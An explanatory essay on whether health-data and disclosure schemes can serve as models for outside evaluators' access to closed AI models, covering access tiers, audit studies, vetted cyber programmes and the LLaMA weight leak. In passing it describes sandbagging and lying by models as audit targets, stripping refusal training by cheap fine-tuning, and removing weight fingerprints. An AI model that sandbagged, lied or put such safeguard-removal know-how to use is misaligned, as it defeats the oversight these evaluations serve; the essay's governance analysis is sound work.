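# Where data-access and disclosure precedents fail as models for AI model access

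## What the precedents control, and what researchers need from a model

Medicine and official statistics have long let outside researchers study records too sensitive to publish. A researcher applies, signs an agreement, works under supervision and takes away only what a reviewer has cleared. In computer security, an outsider who finds a flaw in a product customarily tells the maker before telling the public. AI companies now face a similar demand for controlled access. The developer of a closed AI model, the company that trained it, keeps the model on its own computers and lets everyone else send it text and read the replies. Evaluators, the outside people and organisations that test models or check a developer's safety claims, often need more than the replies. Because the older schemes already exist, people regularly propose them as precedents. Can the rules that let a researcher study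 hospital records also govern the study of a closed AI model?

### The Five Safes and one ordinary project

Many custodians, the bodies that hold sensitive data, organise their rules around a framework called the Five Safes. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) traces it to a data laboratory at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency. The custodian asks five questions about each request. Is the use lawful, ethical and sensible (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted (safe people)? How much could the data reveal about a person (safe data)? Does the setting where users work limit misuse and mistakes (safe settings)? Could the results identify anyone (safe outputs)? The custodian must judge the answers together, so a strict setting can make up for detailed data, and data safe enough to publish doesn't need a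 secure setting.

For example, the University of Manchester has an agreement with NHS England running from February 2026 to February 2028, according to the *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, the campaign group medConfidential's copy of the official list. The agreement covers hospital admissions, emergency care and death registrations. The team has "system access", meaning it analyses the records on the custodian's machines and never receives a copy.

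To get that far, a team must apply. According to NHS England's *Transparency Notice*, staff then vet the applicants and their research purpose and check that the request is lawful. In the Manchester case, an advisory group discussed the project in September 2025, five months before the agreement began. Such waits are normal. In the comparable scheme that ONS runs, the median project in the year to September 2026 took 50 working days to win approval, including the time researchers spent answering queries, and another 17 before the data were ready. The ONS scheme is slow, but it operates at scale, with 868 projects under way in July 2026.

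Suppose a team now wants to take out a table of emergency admissions by hospital. NHS England's *Output your results* requires the table to hold summary figures only. The team must replace every count under 10 with a 0 or an asterisk and round larger counts to the nearest 5. It must also describe the table in plain language and supply the underlying numbers separately, so that the checker can see whether anyone could work out a small count. The team receives a decision within three working days. ONS also uses 10 as its default threshold, and the Department for Education (DfE) explains that this number is high enough to protect people across many datasets and easy for staff to check against. When the project ends, the team follows a closure process or, if it received a copy of the data, certifies that it has destroyed the copy, as NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* requires.

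### What the schemes take for granted

All of this rests on some ideas about records that nobody needs to write down, because for records they are roughly true.

One assumption behind the data-access precedents is that the object of study is passive. A hospital record showing that a patient stayed four nights doesn't change when people query it, and it does nothing by itself. A model, by contrast, produces new text or code whenever somebody runs it, and further training can turn it into something its developer never released.

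The schemes also assume that the harm to prevent is disclosure. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for UK statisticians, defines this as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. Suppression and rounding guard against that, but a model's user can do harm without learning a fact about anyone. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse.

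Results in these schemes are small summaries, such as tables of rounded counts, that a checker can read line by line. An evaluator may want to take away thousands of transcripts, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or a retrained copy of the model.

A developer also has a commercial interest in what evaluators find, because it sells the model and their findings can delay its release. NHS England, the custodian of hospital records, is not in the business of selling them, though a study of emergency admissions may still embarrass a hospital and perhaps NHS England itself.

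The security precedent also assumes that the maker can fix the flaw. Finders keep the flaw private for a while because they expect a repair. A model's developer may block one harmful prompt while other prompts still produce the same behaviour.

How much these strains matter depends on which parts of a model an evaluator has to touch.

### What a model is made of

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with input text. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the necessary hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture can run the model. The hardware for a large model is expensive but obtainable. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, cost at least $200,000. They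 add that models running on users' own machines are hard or impossible to monitor.

The program handles text in tokens, which are often smaller than words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which may split into "com", "put" and "ation". As the tokens pass through the model's layers, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. What comes out at the end is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

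p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. With three candidate tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0, and T equal to 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

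Someone who sees only a model's text sees the sampled answer but not its probability. Suppose a model gives an alarming one-token answer to a certain question once in ten thousand draws. An evaluator who sees only text will need about ten thousand queries, on average, to see that answer, while one who can read its probability needs a single query.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Nearly all the papers used text generated by a model, which was often enough for researchers testing behaviour, but other fields needed more. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment (getting models to behave as their users want) involved fine-tuning a model. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside, relied solely on a developer's public interface. One interviewee said "You'd need everything" about that kind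 of work.

Researchers wanted information as well as access. One had published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed a certain kind of fine-tuning, then learned from several sources that the model had not been fine-tuned that way. The academics also described whole projects they had dropped for lack of access. The survey is old for this field, since its papers date from April 2023 or earlier, and its remark that interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models reflects that period. Its finding that different questions need different kinds of access has held up better.

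Casper and colleagues made this argument for audits in *Black-box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to Charnock and colleagues, they argue that testing a model through questions and answers has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off), while access to the model's internals lets evaluators try more kinds of tests. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

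### Three levels of access

The 2026 paper responds to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access means seeing only outputs, grey-box access means seeing or changing some of the internals, and white-box access means full access to the internals. Each level includes the one before.

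| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model before release, including versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch off safety filters | Standing instructions to the model, topics left out of training, safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
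| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; change how tokens are drawn; read token probabilities and filter responses | Tool settings, methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change activations; read logits and gradients (how the result would shift with each weight); fine-tune towards a goal the evaluator defines; test the filters directly | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that hang on the result |

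An evaluator may want to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. With ordinary public access, the model refuses and the evaluator learns little. At AL1, the evaluator can give the same request to a version without refusal training, with the filters off, and find out whether the model can do what it refused to do. AL2 allows a harder test, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model on intrusion tasks. If the model goes from performing poorly to performing well after a little training, it probably already had the ability. Neither level settles whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To investigate that, the evaluator would look at the model's activations, which become available at AL3.

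Under AL3, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let an evaluator work on the internals through an interface. The paper's general description of grey-box access includes looking at activations, but its list for AL2 leaves them out.

In January 2026, the access evaluators actually got fell short of these levels. External evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while even the lowest level includes 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

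### How much access an audit needs

Until recently, the case for deeper access rested on argument and scattered experiments. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-offs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform audits, and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

One audit used a probe to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group of people and for another. Deeper access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. That makes sense, since the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, which are already visible without deeper access.

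Another audit tested whether a probe could detect cheating by the developer. The probe sent a query and had to tell whether the developer had replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. The logit added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The data schemes never had to let researchers check for this kind of substitution, because no custodian of hospital records has had to plan for researchers who suspect it of swapping records.

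The lie-detection test comes closest to current practice. It used four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and replies already labelled as honest or as lies. Activations from the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra queries partly made up for the lack of activations. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and that one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

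This finding doesn't fit the three levels well, because the most useful item for catching lies, one layer of activations, is just outside the AL2 list. A developer who treats the levels as fixed packages would have to either grant AL3, with everything else it includes, or withhold the one thing the evaluator needs. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can mix levels, and these figures are a good reason to do so.

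The fairness and cheating tests used toy classifiers with five inputs, and the lie detectors generalized poorly. With full access and the most data, the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training set and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance, and extra access sometimes made results worse. A regulator therefore could not base an access rule directly on these curves. They do show that "more access is better" is too simple, and that for some audits a developer who refuses access to internals could offer more queries instead.

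### Two views of borrowed safeguards

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably contain the risks of deeper access with methods already in use elsewhere, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, logs of every file opened, non-disclosure agreements, and supervised reading rooms on the developer's premises. They also suggest interfaces that let an evaluator analyse a model without holding its weights. They regard AL2 as clearly feasible today. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), which says that security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers and to monitor and limit what they see.

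This argument has considerable support, since many of the controls apply to people and places, and a person can walk out with a secret in much the same way whether it concerns a drug trial or a model. The support is weaker for AL3, the deepest level of access, where the argument relies on analogy with other industries and no one has tested it on a closed model. Some of the technical tools are also unfinished. Charnock and colleagues concede that privacy-preserving methods must become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves (sealed computing environments that none of the parties can look into) still require everyone to be online at once.

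The opposing view is that models differ in kind, and data custodians provide some of the best evidence for it. Ritchie, who originated the Five Safes, and colleagues argue in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (2023) that trained models carry a "qualitatively different type of disclosure risk" from ordinary statistics, and that checking them remains specialist work. ONS lets researchers use machine learning inside its secure environment, but they may take out only tables, charts, reports or code, and they may not bring a model file in. Ball's *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (2025) similarly requires trained AI models to stay inside an NHS environment in the north of England for now.

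That evidence applies only indirectly to closed models. The custodians worry that a model trained on patients' records may reveal information about those patients, whereas the concerns about an evaluator studying a commercial model are different, such as the spread of dangerous abilities. The narrower lesson for closed models is that the people with the most practice at clearing results for release have found that their usual checks cannot clear a model, but they have kept the vetting and the secure environment around the work.

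Much therefore depends on whether an interface can give evaluators useful results about a model's internals without showing them the internals. Bucknall and Trager asked their interviewees, who disagreed. One thought it feasible for some methods, because a researcher can trace which parts of a model produce a behaviour without seeing the actual numbers. Another thought any such tool would still reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and size of the components.

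## Vetting researchers and approving their purposes

Even if developers can build such an interface, someone still has to decide who may use it and for what. Data custodians apply one test to the person and another to the purpose.

### How custodians apply the two tests

To pass the test of the person, a researcher usually needs accreditation, which requires relevant qualifications or experience and training in how to handle confidential data. The researcher's employer, often a university, also signs an agreement and can lose its own access after a breach, so it has a reason to supervise. Some agencies also swear in outside researchers. The US Census Bureau, for example, gives them Special Sworn Status, which binds them to the same confidentiality rules as its employees. Under the US Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, a sworn researcher who knowingly discloses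 protected data to someone not entitled to receive it commits a felony and can go to prison, regardless of what the employer's agreement says.

A committee then compares the data requested with the project the applicants describe. Suppose a team wants to know whether patients admitted at weekends die more often than others. It needs dates of admission, diagnoses, ages and dates of death for adults at certain hospitals over certain years. If the team also requests home addresses, the committee can ask why and remove that column without stopping the study. The variables and the population limit what anyone can do with the data, so the committee doesn't have to work out the applicants' private intentions. A dishonest applicant could invent a project that needs sensitive columns, but would still have to get the information past the people who check results.

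### Two requests that look the same

Suppose two teams apply to a developer for access to a new model. One advises a government on whether the model is safe to release, and the other is a front for a criminal gang. Both say they want to find out whether the model can turn published software flaws into working break-in tools. Both ask for a month's access to a version without refusal training and with the safety filters off.

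The committee finds that each request fits its stated purpose exactly. Narrowing the requests doesn't help it tell the teams apart either, since a narrower test weakens the evaluation and is still useful to the gang. If the model succeeds, both teams have the same working tools at the end of the month. An evaluator's positive finding is itself dangerous material, unlike the table from the weekend study, which harms nobody. Tests of biological capabilities have the same problem, because a transcript that proves the model gave serious help also contains that help.

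Developers know about this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", meaning the same ability serves defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code and may want either to fix them or to exploit them.

OpenAI's answer was to decide requests based on who is asking. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how different versions of a model respond to the same request. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate a known flaw, while the version for vetted users built the demonstration. That version refused a further request to try the demonstration on a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, went ahead. Nothing in the second request showed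 who owned the server.

Ownership does make purposes easier to check in computer security. A company's in-house testers who apply for Anthropic's middle tier must confirm that somebody with authority over each system has authorised each test in advance, and a reviewer can ask for proof. Biological hazards have no similar owner to ask. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose consistent with the applicant's "institutional mission", which is close to being a second test of the applicant. Even in computer security, a reviewer can learn little from permission to attack a practice network about where the resulting tool will go.

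### Who might apply, and what binds them

Because approving purposes is a weaker safeguard for model access, more depends on vetting researchers, which is also harder. A custodian of hospital records mostly has to worry about carelessness and curiosity. But a closed model's dangerous abilities could attract a state that can afford to set up a convincing research institute, and a rival company would gain from learning what an unreleased model can do.

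The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, which include the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, the risk that someone compels the organisation to give access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Compulsion is an awkward addition to the person test, because an honest researcher with a spotless record can fail it if her government can demand her files.

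Nationality can also become a condition of access, and developers may be unable to check it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

A contract usually binds an approved applicant. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a customer declares that it has controls against misuse by its staff and a named person who oversees the access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A false statement on the form is a material breach, and OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. The customer also agrees to cover certain costs if misuse leads to third-party claims. OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity customers, in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, go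 further and remove the usual limits on the customer's liability.

These sanctions matter to a company with assets and a reputation but have much less effect on an individual. Somebody who uses a model to break into a network commits a crime whatever the contract says, but a researcher who passes a dangerous transcript to a friend may have done little more than break the employer's contract. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a contract or a statute. For everyone else, a legislature could create a sworn status for evaluators, and public bodies could vet them, as EU regulators do for researchers who study online platforms.

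In the meantime, some evaluators set their own confidentiality rules. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, described its policy in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only inside one project team, and puts information about unreleased models at the restricted end. Staff give each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's replies. METR checks backgrounds and references when it hires, rehearses awkward questions with each newcomer and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It also warns staff against telling anyone that METR does not have access to a model, because the listener could work out by elimination which models it does have.

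That is the organisation's own account, and the outside certificate it cites, a SOC 2 Type I, covers the design of its controls at one date, not how well they work over time. METR's policy also differs from a statistics law in that it mainly protects the companies METR evaluates, rather than the people in the records. Staff can comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and outside official publications they should avoid remarks such as that no laboratory is close to managing a certain task. This is a real drawback, because the public may want to hear METR's judgement.

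*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the need-to-know principle to auditors by proposing two tiers of access. Generalist auditors read policies, governance documents and staff records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators may examine the weights, the results of dangerous-capability tests and the records of security incidents, but only in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data. The proposal draws on the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential information about banks, which restrict access by role, purpose and sensitivity.

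Gomez and colleagues wrote for auditors who report to the developer's own board, so they did not have to work out how to vet outsiders the developer did not choose. Their division of roles would still help with outsiders. Someone checking whether a safety committee met before a release doesn't need the same clearance as someone who handles weights, and vetting everyone to the higher standard would waste time and exclude people needlessly.

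### The vetted-access programmes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both built vetting schemes during 2026, mainly for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. The table draws on OpenAI's biology terms, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Red teams, which appear in several rows, are testers who attack a system with its owner's permission.

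| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Checks and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models without the system-level cyber filters | Identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced vulnerability research or red-teaming | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less | As for Blue |
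| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission | The main models, for approved biological work | Proof of identity and affiliation, a named overseer, reports of misuse within 24 hours |
| Anthropic, Defense | Security staff, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers | Malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Identity documents or business verification, stored data |
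| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Background checks, evidence of past work, stored data |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, stored data |

Anthropic stores data from everyone in its programme to watch for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption. By default, people review what the automated checks flag. Some activities, such as extortion and election interference, stay forbidden at every tier. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but doesn't detail what it records.

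These schemes move much faster than the ONS one. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are running late. Anthropic can move faster partly because its reviewers don't have to match a list of variables to a research question. They look mostly at who the applicant is, what work it does and how it secures its accounts.

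OpenAI's figures show that an access tier's name can mislead an evaluator about what it provides. The company tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with all its safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI chose the requests itself, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Nearly all the refusals on these requests come from the model's training, so an evaluator given only "filters off" access will mostly measure the model's willingness to comply and learn little about its ability.

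All the tiers change how readily a model answers, so they are comparable to part of AL1, the black-box level. An evaluator who needs to read activations would have to negotiate that access separately. The programmes are also designed for defenders, and Anthropic warns that organisations that mainly do other work may not qualify. Official evaluators have had a different route. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

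### Does vetting favour large institutions?

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that overly restrictive access could centralise power and stifle critical research. They worry especially about delay, because if today's models are fairly harmless and later ones aren't, safety researchers shut out now will miss the years when they could have learned with the least risk.

The early membership lists lean towards businesses rather than universities. When OpenAI named 17 participants in its cyber programme in April 2026, eight were banks or investment firms, and none was a university. Anthropic had admitted only about 40 organisations to its most capable cyber model by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, went to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI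 launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The access conditions also favour large organisations. A three-person research group, unlike a bank, probably can't accept unlimited liability or issue every tester a managed laptop.

Developers can reply that Anthropic's restricted group had grown to roughly 200 partners by June (Tolomia, 2026). Individuals can also now join the company's Defense tier by providing a passport and possibly a selfie, and OpenAI accepts individuals at both Daybreak tiers. A small testing firm can reach Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and a redacted example of recent work. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits, some of it to specialist security firms such as Trail of Bits.

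Another reply is that most people don't need access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer a model directly. The company therefore lets customers receive a finished product, such as a suggested patch, while the model runs in the background. This may be better than access for a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it's useless to an evaluator who wants to study the behaviour that the product hides.

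So the replies largely answer the objection for defenders but do little to answer it for evaluators. Independent researchers can quickly get a somewhat more permissive model, but the higher Anthropic tiers remain closed to them unless they join an organisation, which most data schemes would also require.

### What survives

Nearly all of the process for vetting researchers carries over to AI model access, including identity and background checks, an employer that is accountable for its staff, and separate clearance for separate roles. Developers also have to ask who could buy or compel the applicant's cooperation, and they have no criminal penalty to rely on unless a legislature creates one.

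Approving a researcher's purpose is still useful for AI model access, but only as a way to set the scope of the work. A committee can't tell from a request whether an evaluator is honest, but it can fix the model version, the targets, the dates and the names of the people involved. A reviewer can then compare the logs with the approved scope. If an evaluator with permission to attack a practice network starts probing a hospital's servers, the reviewer can cut off access without having to work out why. The reviewer can't use the logs to catch someone who stays within scope and later gives a successful result to somebody else. OpenAI concedes in its cyber terms that it doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse, and it combines vetting with other safeguards.

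A developer can cut off access only while it controls the model. Anthropic can withdraw a grant whenever it sees a violation. Meta lost that power over its LLaMA model in 2023, after it sent the weights to approved researchers and somebody leaked them.

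## Giving approved researchers a copy

Meta distributed LLaMA much as genetics repositories had long distributed data. A repository approves an applicant, sends a copy, and relies on a contract to govern what happens afterwards.

### From application to deletion

The US National Institutes of Health runs one such repository, dbGaP, which links people's genetic data to facts about their health. A researcher applies with an official of her institution, and a committee checks that the planned use fits what the participants consented to. The institution then agrees not to pass the data on or try to identify anyone, and it must destroy its copies when the project closes.

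UK Biobank, a charity that follows the health of 500,000 volunteers, opened to researchers in 2012 with a similar scheme, according to its June review (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff checked that applicants were genuine researchers. Their institution signed a three-year contract, and the team downloaded records without names, addresses or health-service numbers. The team had to store the data securely, share them with nobody and delete them at the end. It also had to file an annual report, which UK Biobank checks against the original application.

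At first, UK Biobank gave each team only the variables it needed for a stated question. From 2016, it also gave out broader datasets for exploratory work. By 2024, tens of thousands of researchers had downloaded data.

### Copies that UK Biobank could not get back

A custodian can't see what researchers do with data on their own computers. UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted it after their contracts ended. Many of the 700 may have deleted the data and ignored the paperwork, but UK Biobank doesn't know which. Journals also often ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists accidentally posted participants' data along with their code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

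UK Biobank never sent out whole genome sequences because the files were too big. To make them usable, the charity opened an online platform in 2021 where researchers could analyse data remotely, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the default for everything else. About 200 institutions have exemptions that allow them to download data. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* lists three grounds for an exemption: the platform lacks the necessary software, cloud computing costs too much, or the work needs more computing power than the platform can supply. People who study AI models could make the same complaints about a developer's servers. By July 2026 the charity had stopped taking new exemption requests, according to UK Biobank's *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026).

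UK Biobank's platform didn't end the copying of its data. On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. At least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). In two of the cases, the lead researcher said somebody outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified the records on its platform and then exported them. Researchers could download their results without anyone checking whether they contained individual records. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data.

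UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, planned to reopen it in phases from September, with no downloads of results at first, and only for institutions that had deleted old data as required. The reopening was delayed, and Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that in mid-November the platform had passed an independent security check but still needed approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's notice for a December 16 users' meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), mentions a staged reopening.

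The charity is also trying to recall data that legitimate researchers downloaded earlier, as Moran reported in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (2026). An institution that wants to keep working with the data has to show that it deleted its old copies, but this requirement won't influence anyone who kept a copy in secret.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Anyone could download the code that ran them, but people had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. It offered them to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, under a licence that allowed research but not commercial use.

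A week later, on March 3, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads a file can also supply it to others. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but kept approving researchers. It acknowledged that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

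Outsiders soon made the models easier to use. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smaller models on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford team presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. Meta's licence allowed the team's academic research, but people who had downloaded the weights from BitTorrent could do the same fine-tuning for the same price.

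On June 6 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticised the "seemingly minimal" protections around the release and asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA had written a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, a request ChatGPT refused. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses.

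The LLaMA leak is good evidence that an application form and a licence can fail within days. It is weaker evidence that such a failure does great damage, because the models had limited capabilities by today's standards and no major attack is known to have depended on them.

### What happens after each kind of leak

A leaked health record can harm the person it describes, for instance if an employer learns of a diagnosis, but somebody first has to work out whose record it is. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's cooperation, though it accepts that a motivated person could identify someone by combining its data with other sources. The people at risk are mainly those in the dataset and perhaps their relatives.

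Anyone who obtains leaked weights has a working tool that they can use to harm people who have never heard of the model. They can also alter it. A developer's filters usually run on its own servers, so a leaked copy doesn't include them, and cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's training to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that models with public weights come with "no undo button", and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it.

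Neither a leaked dataset nor leaked model weights can be recalled. A data custodian can limit the loss in advance by giving each team only the columns it needs, but a developer has to give every recipient the whole model, because a model with half its layers missing doesn't run properly.

That makes the number of recipients very important. Suppose each institution has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n institutions is

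1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to about 2 per cent a year for 20 institutions and 78 per cent for 1,500, the number that UK Biobank allowed to download. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a careful laboratory may do much better. Still, a custodian that suffers one leak may lose one project's variables, while a developer loses the complete model.

### Finding the leaker

Fingerprinting makes each copy slightly different, so anyone who finds a leaked copy can tell where it came from. UK Biobank traced the Xianyu listings in roughly this way. Its records carry pseudonymous identifiers that it can match to particular projects, so it could link a screenshot to a hospital.

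A developer could similarly mark each copy of a model by slightly changing its weights, or by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. A leaker might remove the mark by fine-tuning the model, rounding its weights or averaging two copies. Özcan and colleagues hope that better tracing will one day make wider release safer, but concede that people can still get around current techniques.

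Even a mark that survives may not identify who was responsible. In one of the Xianyu cases, the identifiers in a seller's screenshot matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller belonged to a different project in Shanghai. In June, UK Biobank still had no clear explanation.

Fingerprinting is useful mainly for preventing leaks, because a researcher who expects to be caught will take more care. After a leak, the developer can use it to identify whom to ban or sue. Even if Meta had identified its leaker on March 4, the weights would still have been on BitTorrent.

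### Biobanks as a pattern for risky weights

Özcan and colleagues would allow open release of most models but propose licensed copies for some of the most capable ones. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefits, the developer could let "credentialed researchers" download it, using practices from dbGaP and UK Biobank. Özcan and colleagues argue that such repositories admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards that protect against leaks and misuse.

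The UK Biobank half of this precedent was already out of date when it was cited in July 2025, because the charity had stopped ordinary downloads a year earlier. Evidence published since then makes the precedent look weaker. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. UK Biobank has had at least three of these problems with its records: compromised credentials, accidental exposure, and access that persists after it should have ended. A developer that sent weights to universities would have to expect all three, and its files would attract thieves more than UK Biobank's records do.

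The proposal is also in tension with a claim elsewhere in *Beyond the Binary* that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. The two don't contradict each other, because a contract with a university is easier to enforce than a licence for the whole world. But the contract binds only the people who signed it, and the suspects in the Xianyu cases included people who weren't registered on the project.

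Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes as well as downloads, so that researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights, and they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. They also discuss technical protections, such as encrypting the weights so that only authorised users can modify the model, or making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but describe these as early-stage. Unlearning would be a poor fit for some evaluators, because someone measuring a model's knowledge of pathogens needs the version that still has it.

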